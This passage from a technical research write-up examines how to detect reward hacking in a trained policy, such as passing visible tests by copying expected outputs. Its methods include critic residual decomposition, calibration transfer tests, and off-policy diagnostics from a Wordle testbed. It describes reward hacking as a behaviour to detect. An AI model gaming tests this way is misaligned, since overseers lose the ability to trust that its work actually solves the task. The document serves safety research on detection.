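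Comparing the mean proxy and gold scores on each problem before and after the removal would help show whether the model replaced exploits with real solutions. If the proxy score fell and the gold score rose, it would have done so. If the proxy score fell but the gold score stayed low, the model would have stopped using exploits without solving the problem, even though it may still have been able to.

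## What the critics' errors can show

Suppose an intended critic gives a half-written program a 90% chance of passing the complete test suite, and the finished program fails. The *residual*, the return minus the critic's prediction, is −0.9. This one failure means little, because one in ten programs with an accurate forecast of 90% should fail. If programs for certain problems fail much more often than forecast, the policy's goal could be the reason, but so could a badly fitted critic or a careless reviewer.

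### Separating the sources of error

Let V(s) be the policy's true value in situation s, and let o be the part of the situation that the critic receives as input. The critic outputs V̂(o). The true return is G, and the recorded label is Y, which may contain a mistake. Finally, let m_old(o) be the average value of all situations with input o in the critic's training data, and m_new(o) the same average in the data under study. Then

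$$Y-\hat V(o)=\underbrace{(Y-G)}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{(G-V(s))}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{(V(s)-m_{\text{new}}(o))}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{(m_{\text{new}}(o)-m_{\text{old}}(o))}_{\text{data shift}}+\underbrace{(m_{\text{old}}(o)-\hat V(o))}_{\text{fitting error}}$$

The equation is exact, because everything on the right cancels except Y and V̂(o).

Label noise and fitting error come from the investigator's own tools, so neither is evidence about what the policy pursues.

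Chance error comes from the policy's random choice of tokens and any randomness in its environment. For a pass-or-fail signal, its average square is V(1 − V), where V is the probability of passing, so it gives no information beyond V. It can still mislead someone who compares two critics. If, on every problem, a policy passes the visible tests 95% of the time and the complete suite 60% of the time, even perfect critics have average squared errors of 0.0475 and 0.24 at the prompt. The proxy seems five times as predictable only because its pass rate is closer to 100%.

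Critic errors caused by missing information or data shift can be evidence about the policy's goal. These errors depend on how the policy's return changes when the situation does, and a policy that pursues a reward should adjust its behavior to keep earning it.

What counts as missing information depends on where in the answer the critic makes its prediction. *EasyPPO* (2026), a paper on stabilizing critics, separates the variance of the return from a prompt into two parts, where $s_t$ is the prefix at step t:

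$$\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s_t)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left[V^{\pi}(s_t)\right]$$

Suppose a policy passes a problem half the time, so the variance of the outcome at the prompt is 0.25. Halfway through, half its attempts have a 90% chance of passing and the other half have a 10% chance. The values then have a variance of 0.16, and the remaining 0.09 comes from chance in the second half of the attempt. A perfect critic therefore has a mean squared error of 0.25 at the prompt and 0.09 halfway through.

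A common summary of a critic's quality is *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the returns. The perfect critic in this example scores only 0.64 halfway through. In *Le Critique* (2026), critics with access to privileged information explained more variance than ordinary critics in every environment tested, so a low score may reflect a lack of information instead of a poor fit. According to *EVPO* (2026), a critic that scores zero or below predicts no better than a constant. Explained variance also ignores constant offsets, so a critic whose forecasts are all 0.3 too high scores as well as an accurate one. An investigator should also check the average residual.

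### A coin missing from the critics' input

In the corridor of cells 0 to 5, suppose the coin is in cell 0 or cell 5 equally often and the critics' input leaves out its position. The agent still starts in cell 2, and each extra step before a reward still costs 10% of it. Compare the agent that always moves right with one that walks to the coin, and suppose the episode ends when an agent reaches the coin. The best prediction under each signal is the average of the two returns:

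| Policy | Signal | Return, coin in cell 5 | Return, coin in cell 0 | Critic's prediction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | Proxy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| | Intended | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Seeks the coin | Proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| | Intended | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.045 |

For the agent that always moves right, the intended critic's residual is +0.405 when the coin is on the right and −0.405 when it is on the left, while the proxy critic makes no error. For the coin seeker, the proxy critic has the large error. The intended critic has an error of only 0.045, which arises because the coin is one step closer when it is on the left.

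The pattern reverses because the coin seeker changes its route when the coin moves. Its intended return therefore stays nearly steady, while its proxy return depends on where the coin is. The other agent never changes its route, so its proxy return is steady and its intended return varies. Similarly, a thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees by using more heating in cold weather, so someone who doesn't know the weather can predict the room's temperature well but not the heating bill.

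The size of the contrast depends on how much the goals conflict. If the episode continued after the coin seeker reached the coin, and it then walked to the right-hand end, it would arrive on step 7 when the coin was on the left. Its proxy return would be 0.53 instead of 0, and the proxy critic's error would fall from 0.405 to 0.14.

This small example doesn't need a neural network, since each error is just half the difference between two returns. Critics become useful when every situation is different, as with programming problems. An investigator could plant a wrong expected output in the visible tests of half the problems, then fit both critics to predict results from the problem statements, without the tests or the program. A model that always writes correct programs would pass the complete suite every time and the visible tests half the time. The proxy critic would predict 0.5 and be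 off by 0.5 on each problem, while the intended critic would make no error. If a model instead satisfied the visible tests whatever they contained, and wrote a correct program only when those tests were correct, the proxy critic would make no error and the intended critic would be off by 0.5.

Other causes can produce the same pattern. An agent that moves right only from habit and an agent that cannot move left both have exactly the same residuals. The investigator therefore still needs a separate test of capability.

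A poor critic can also make the coin seeker look like the agent that always moves right. Suppose the intended critic has barely trained and predicts 0.45 for the coin seeker. It then misses by 0.36 and 0.45, close to the 0.405 for the other agent. If the investigator also leaves the coin's position in the proxy critic's input by mistake, the proxy critic makes no error, and the two agents' results look nearly the same. The investigator can detect the problem from the signs of the residuals, because the intended critic's are both positive and average 0.405, whereas errors from missing information alone average zero. Both critics should also have the same inputs, architecture and amount of data.

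### Fitting where the signals agree

An investigator can also test the policy under data shift. With the policy frozen, they fit critics on problems where the proxy reward and the intended-goal signal give every answer the same score, then apply those critics to problems where the two differ. If the policy pursues the proxy, the critics' forecasts should remain accurate for the proxy reward and become inaccurate for the intended-goal signal.

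In the corridor, a critic fitted with the coin always in cell 5 predicts a return of 0.81 from the starting cell, for either agent and for either the proxy or the intended reward. When the coin moves to cell 0, that prediction still matches the proxy return of the agent that always moves right, but is off by 0.81 for its intended return. For the agent that seeks the coin, the prediction is off by 0.81 for the proxy return and by 0.09 for the intended return.

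With pass-or-fail signals, the investigator checks *calibration*. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), this means that about 80% of the responses that a reward model scores at 0.8 should be correct. The paper also requires this to remain true as the policy changes. In the transfer test, it must also hold as the problems change.

Suppose the critic forecasts a success probability of about 0.8 for each of 400 new problems, and the policy writes one program for each. If 78% of the programs pass the visible tests and 35% pass the complete suite, the forecast is accurate for the proxy but not for the intended goal. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between the forecast and the 35% pass rate. Four hundred programs for only ten problems would be much weaker evidence, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

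This test uses less information from critics than it seems to. Because the labels agree during fitting, one forecast V̂ serves for both signals, and the difference between the residuals is

$$(\tilde R-\hat V)-(R^*-\hat V)=\tilde R-R^*$$

The critic cancels out, leaving the difference between the scores. The critic only provides an expected level, which shows whether the proxy score is higher than expected or the intended score is lower than expected.

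That level matters when the new problems may be harder. If the pass rate on the complete suite falls from 80% to 35%, the policy may be passing the visible tests at the expense of correctness, or the problems may just be harder for it. If difficulty explains the drop, a critic that accounts for it would forecast about 35%, but one that doesn't would still forecast 80%, and its error would look like evidence of a proxy goal. A critic can carry over the wrong feature, as the CoinRun critic did when its output stayed high at the end wall with no coin there.

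The investigator can reduce this problem by planting a wrong expected output in the visible tests and changing nothing else. This separates the signals without making the task harder, so the forecast for the original task remains a fair standard for correctness. The policy should attempt both versions. If it solves the original as forecast and fails the complete suite only when a visible test is wrong, difficulty is a poor explanation for the failure.

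### How accurate critics are on long answers

These tests assume that critics are accurate enough for their remaining errors to be informative. Recent work on mathematical reasoning has had mixed results. All the critics in that work predict a single reward, so the results show how far to trust a critic, but not whether two critics can reveal a goal.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic alongside a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 563,000 solutions with verified outcomes, and then froze it. They cut 1,024 solutions short at various lengths and used the critic to predict the final results. After 256 tokens, the critic's scores mainly reflected how hard each problem was for the policy, since 99.6% of the variation in scores was between problems. The overall AUROC was 0.958, but it fell to 0.53, close to chance, for ranking different attempts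 at the same problem.

| Tokens shown to the critic | AUROC over all problems | AUROC within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 |

The transfer test requires the critic to recognize difficulty, but recognizing difficulty doesn't show which attempts at a problem will hack. The within-problem figures are also fairly uncertain, since only 46 of the 128 problems had both correct and incorrect attempts.

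*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) found a similar progression in language models that refine a noisy version of a text over many steps. Critics of the base policy predicted success at close to chance on the first step, became useful about a quarter of the way through, and were almost perfect in the last third.

A critic that ranks answers well may still give bad probabilities. Between two checkpoints of Li and colleagues' critic, overall AUROC rose from 0.923 to 0.930, while the best cutoff for separating correct from incorrect answers moved from 0.46 to 1.08. More than half the later checkpoint's scores were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be probabilities. An investigator can design a critic to output only values between 0 and 1, but still has to check its calibration on fresh answers.

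The frozen critic also tended to give longer attempts lower scores, even among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome (correlation −0.43). This length bias could distort a search for hacking. A program that copies expected outputs may be much shorter than a real solution, so an intended critic with this bias would overestimate its chance of being correct, and the bias would produce a large residual.

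Li and colleagues then used the frozen critic, with a correction for length and a pass-or-fail cutoff, as the reward for further training. The critic's ranking of answers showed no significant decline over 310 steps, but its calibration got worse. The share of answers it accepted was at first at most 1 percentage point above the share that were correct, and by step 300 it was about 5 points above. Freezing the policy prevents this kind of drift, but a change in the problems could have a similar effect.

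The critic failed more severely on unfamiliar answers. When a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off nearly every solution, only 21% of the answers the critic accepted were correct, compared with 89% under the longer limits. Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect critic, because few answers were correct under the short limit, so incorrect answers made up a larger share of those accepted.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for locating a hack within an answer. It tests whether critics can tell if a stretch of reasoning raised or lowered the chance of success. The paper measures the true change by having the policy complete each solution 128 times from each of nine points and comparing the success rates at neighboring points. In one solution, a false claim that an equation had only one root lowered the success rate by 99 percentage points, but the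 critic's prediction rose by 4 points.

In one experiment, the policy was kept fixed while the critics were trained, which is close to fitting a critic after training. A standard critic got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance, and only 51.2% of the time when the noisiest comparisons were left out. Near a success rate of 50%, the difference between two averages of 128 completions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so many of the remaining changes were probably small or uncertain. A sudden decision to copy the expected outputs may be easier to detect. Even so, an investigator who uses a jump between two critics' predictions to find the line where copying begins should check the result by sampling.

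Their remedy uses a fact about pass-or-fail rewards. When the policy adds a token, the odds of success are multiplied by how much likelier that token is in successful completions than in failed ones:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}$$

The TPPO critic outputs a change in the log-odds of success at every token and adds these changes up. For example, if the value is 0.5 and the next token is three times as likely in successes as in failures, the odds go from 1 to 3 and the value rises to 0.75. With the policy fixed, the critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% without the noisiest comparisons. This is a real improvement, but still far from reliable.

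*S3AC* (2026) suggests two reasons why critics learn long answers poorly. The starting policy produces few answers that are both long and correct, and the scoring layer, which starts untrained, can dominate early updates. An investigator who fits a critic after training may face both problems. Adding copies of long, correct answers would help with the shortage, but it would also raise the critic's forecasts. If every successful answer counts three times, a prefix with a true success rate of 50% gets a forecast of 75%. The investigator would have to correct for the extra copies before testing calibration.

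### Ruling out faults in the critic

The most useful check is to compare each suspicious forecast with the average score of many fresh completions, which removes most of the error due to chance. With 128 completions, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.044, so a forecast of 0.9 is clearly wrong if the measured success rate is 0.3. Label noise remains, but a second reviewer can reduce it by scoring a sample of the answers.

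Fresh completions show that a forecast is wrong, but not why. To find out whether data shift is responsible, the investigator refits the critic on the new situations. This requires new completions from the frozen policy, like those Wang and colleagues collected from one fixed model for value-guided search. If refitting removes the error without a change to the critic's inputs or architecture, the old critic lacked the right data. In the corridor, refitting after the coin has moved removes the intended critic's error of 0.81 for the agent that always moves right. If error remains, the investigator next adds the suspected missing fact to the input. In the version with two possible coin positions, adding the coin's position removes all the error for both agents.

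Fitting error is easier to judge with several critics fitted to the same signal. If two separately trained proxy critics typically differ by 0.08, a difference of 0.10 between a proxy critic and an intended critic is unremarkable.

The critics have to be independent enough for this comparison to work. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) train two small critics to guide a larger policy, a method they call AsyPPO. They argue that a single large critic is often inaccurate when the only reward comes at the end of a long answer. But adding a second critic helped little, because both critics started from the same pre-trained model and learned from the same answers, so their predictions were almost identical.

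Liu and colleagues divided the policy's answers to each problem between the critics, so that each critic saw every problem but learned from different attempts. The critics' predictions then differed noticeably. An investigator can do the same with a frozen policy, and could also start the critics from different pre-trained models. Liu and colleagues used only Qwen models as critics, so they did not test how critics from different model families would compare.

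AsyPPO also adjusts training according to how much the critics disagree. Liu and colleagues take close agreement as a sign that the policy has little to learn from that point in the answer, so they leave the 20% of points with the closest agreement out of the main policy update. In one setting where the policy trained on each answer four times, this improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points. They take strong disagreement as a sign that the text there has little to do with the reasoning, and many of the tokens involved were adverbs and interjections. At the 20% of points with the most disagreement, they stop encouraging the policy to explore alternatives.

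These adjustments improved training, but that is only indirect evidence about what the disagreement means. For diagnosis, disagreement between critics of the same signal is best treated as a warning that the forecast depends heavily on which answers the critic learned from, not as evidence about the policy's goal. Critics can also agree and still be wrong, since two CoinRun critics could both rely on the wall.

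### Estimates that fail because the policy has changed

Even an error that remains after these checks may show only that a policy behaves unusually. A policy that has become much better at its task also produces answers unlike those an old critic was trained on. To tell whether an error indicates hacking, the investigator needs to compare the policy with a benign one that has changed by a similar amount.

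*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong forum post from August 2026, attempted this comparison. It tested whether recorded games from one policy could show that another policy was reward hacking, and did not use critics. The study was exploratory, with a single random seed and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its results need replication.

In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The proxy rewarded yellow tiles more than green ones, while the intended-goal signal gave more reward for solving the word quickly. The author certified a policy as a hacker if its proxy score was higher and its intended-goal score lower than those of the model all the policies started from. Seven attempts to produce a hacker through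 reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained models to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles.

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from records of a different policy's behavior. The usual method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to recorded games that the new policy would be more likely to play. If μ is the policy that produced the records and π is the new one, the weight of game i is the product of the probability ratios for its guesses:

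$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here Ĵ is the estimated average return. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of the six guesses recorded in a game, that game gets a weight of 64. A few games can therefore determine the whole estimate when the policies differ a lot.

The *effective sample size* measures this concentration. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

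$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four games with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one game has a weight of 10 and the other three have weights of 1, the effective sample size is 169/103, or about 1.6. The study reports this size as a share of the 2,000 recorded games, and the author decided in advance to distrust any estimate with a share below 0.05, which is an effective sample size of 100 games.

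| New policy | Intended score | Actual proxy score | Estimate from records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, little changed | About the same | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 |
| Worse on both signals | Fell | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 |
| Benign, much improved | Rose | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 |
| Hacker, lightly trained | Fell | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 |
| Hacker that solves more games | Fell slightly | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 |
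| Hacker that rarely solves games | Fell sharply | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 |

The effective sample size collapsed for all three certified hackers that the author evaluated this way. A share that rounds to 0.00 means fewer than 10 of the 2,000 games. But an alarm based on this cutoff would also have flagged the best benign policy, whose share was 0.03, and missed the policy that had become worse on both signals.

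An effective sample size of exactly 0.00 does not pick out only the hackers, because a policy that apparently did no harm to the intended score also had that value. This earlier candidate had passed certification because its intended score fell by 0.051, but two repetitions of its training recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the certification. The certification of the hacker that solves more games also rests on a fairly small fall, 0.038, though by then the author had made the evaluation less noisy by testing every policy on the same secret words.

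The author also counted how often each policy chose words that the original policy would almost never choose. The share was at most 5% for the benign policies in the study and 15% to 16% for the hackers. The withdrawn candidate again does not fit the pattern. Its share was 12%, the same as the degraded policy's. The author points out that a hacker might exploit a proxy using only familiar words, and that a benign policy might prefer unusual ones.

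### Comparing policies that have changed equally

For a fairer test, the author adjusted the randomness of the benign policy's choices until the variance of its importance weights was close to that of the hacker that solves more games. The adjusted policy was still benign, with an intended score of 0.347, compared with 0.256 for the policy that supplied the records. The author could not match the other two hackers this way, because the benign policy played too badly once its weights varied enough.

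The author then compared six diagnostics on 20 subsets of the recorded games, including the effective sample size, the largest weight, and the share of the total weight in the top 1% of games. Four of the six separated the hacker from the matched policy in the expected direction. To count as specific to hacking, however, a diagnostic also had to correlate more strongly with the estimated difference between proxy and intended scores than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. None of the six met this criterion, though the effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value against the 0.50 required.

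This negative result is also limited, because the estimated difference between the scores relies on the same collapsed weights, which makes it an unreliable standard for judging the diagnostics. The match also equalized the variance of the weights but not their averages. The effective sample size depends on both, so it could still separate the two policies. Whether two policies have changed "equally" therefore depends on how change is measured.

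The study suggests that when an estimate fails, an investigator should evaluate the policy directly before judging whether it is hacking. Every verdict of hacking in the study came from letting the policy play and scoring its games with both signals. An investigator with a frozen language model can usually do the same. Importance weighting would rarely be a good substitute, because it multiplies together a probability ratio for every token. If one model is just 1% more likely than another to choose each token of a 1,000-token answer, the answer's weight is about 21,000.

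The same caution applies to a critic fitted to an earlier version of a model. Before treating its errors as a warning sign, the investigator could train a benign copy of the earlier version on the complete suite until its answers differ from the original's as much as the suspected model's do, measured by KL divergence, for instance. Both models would then attempt the same new problems. If the old intended critic overestimates the suspected model's success much more than the benign copy's, the change in behavior alone is less likely to explain the errors. If it misjudges both models equally, its errors are no reason to suspect one more than the other, and the investigator has to compare the two models' scores directly.
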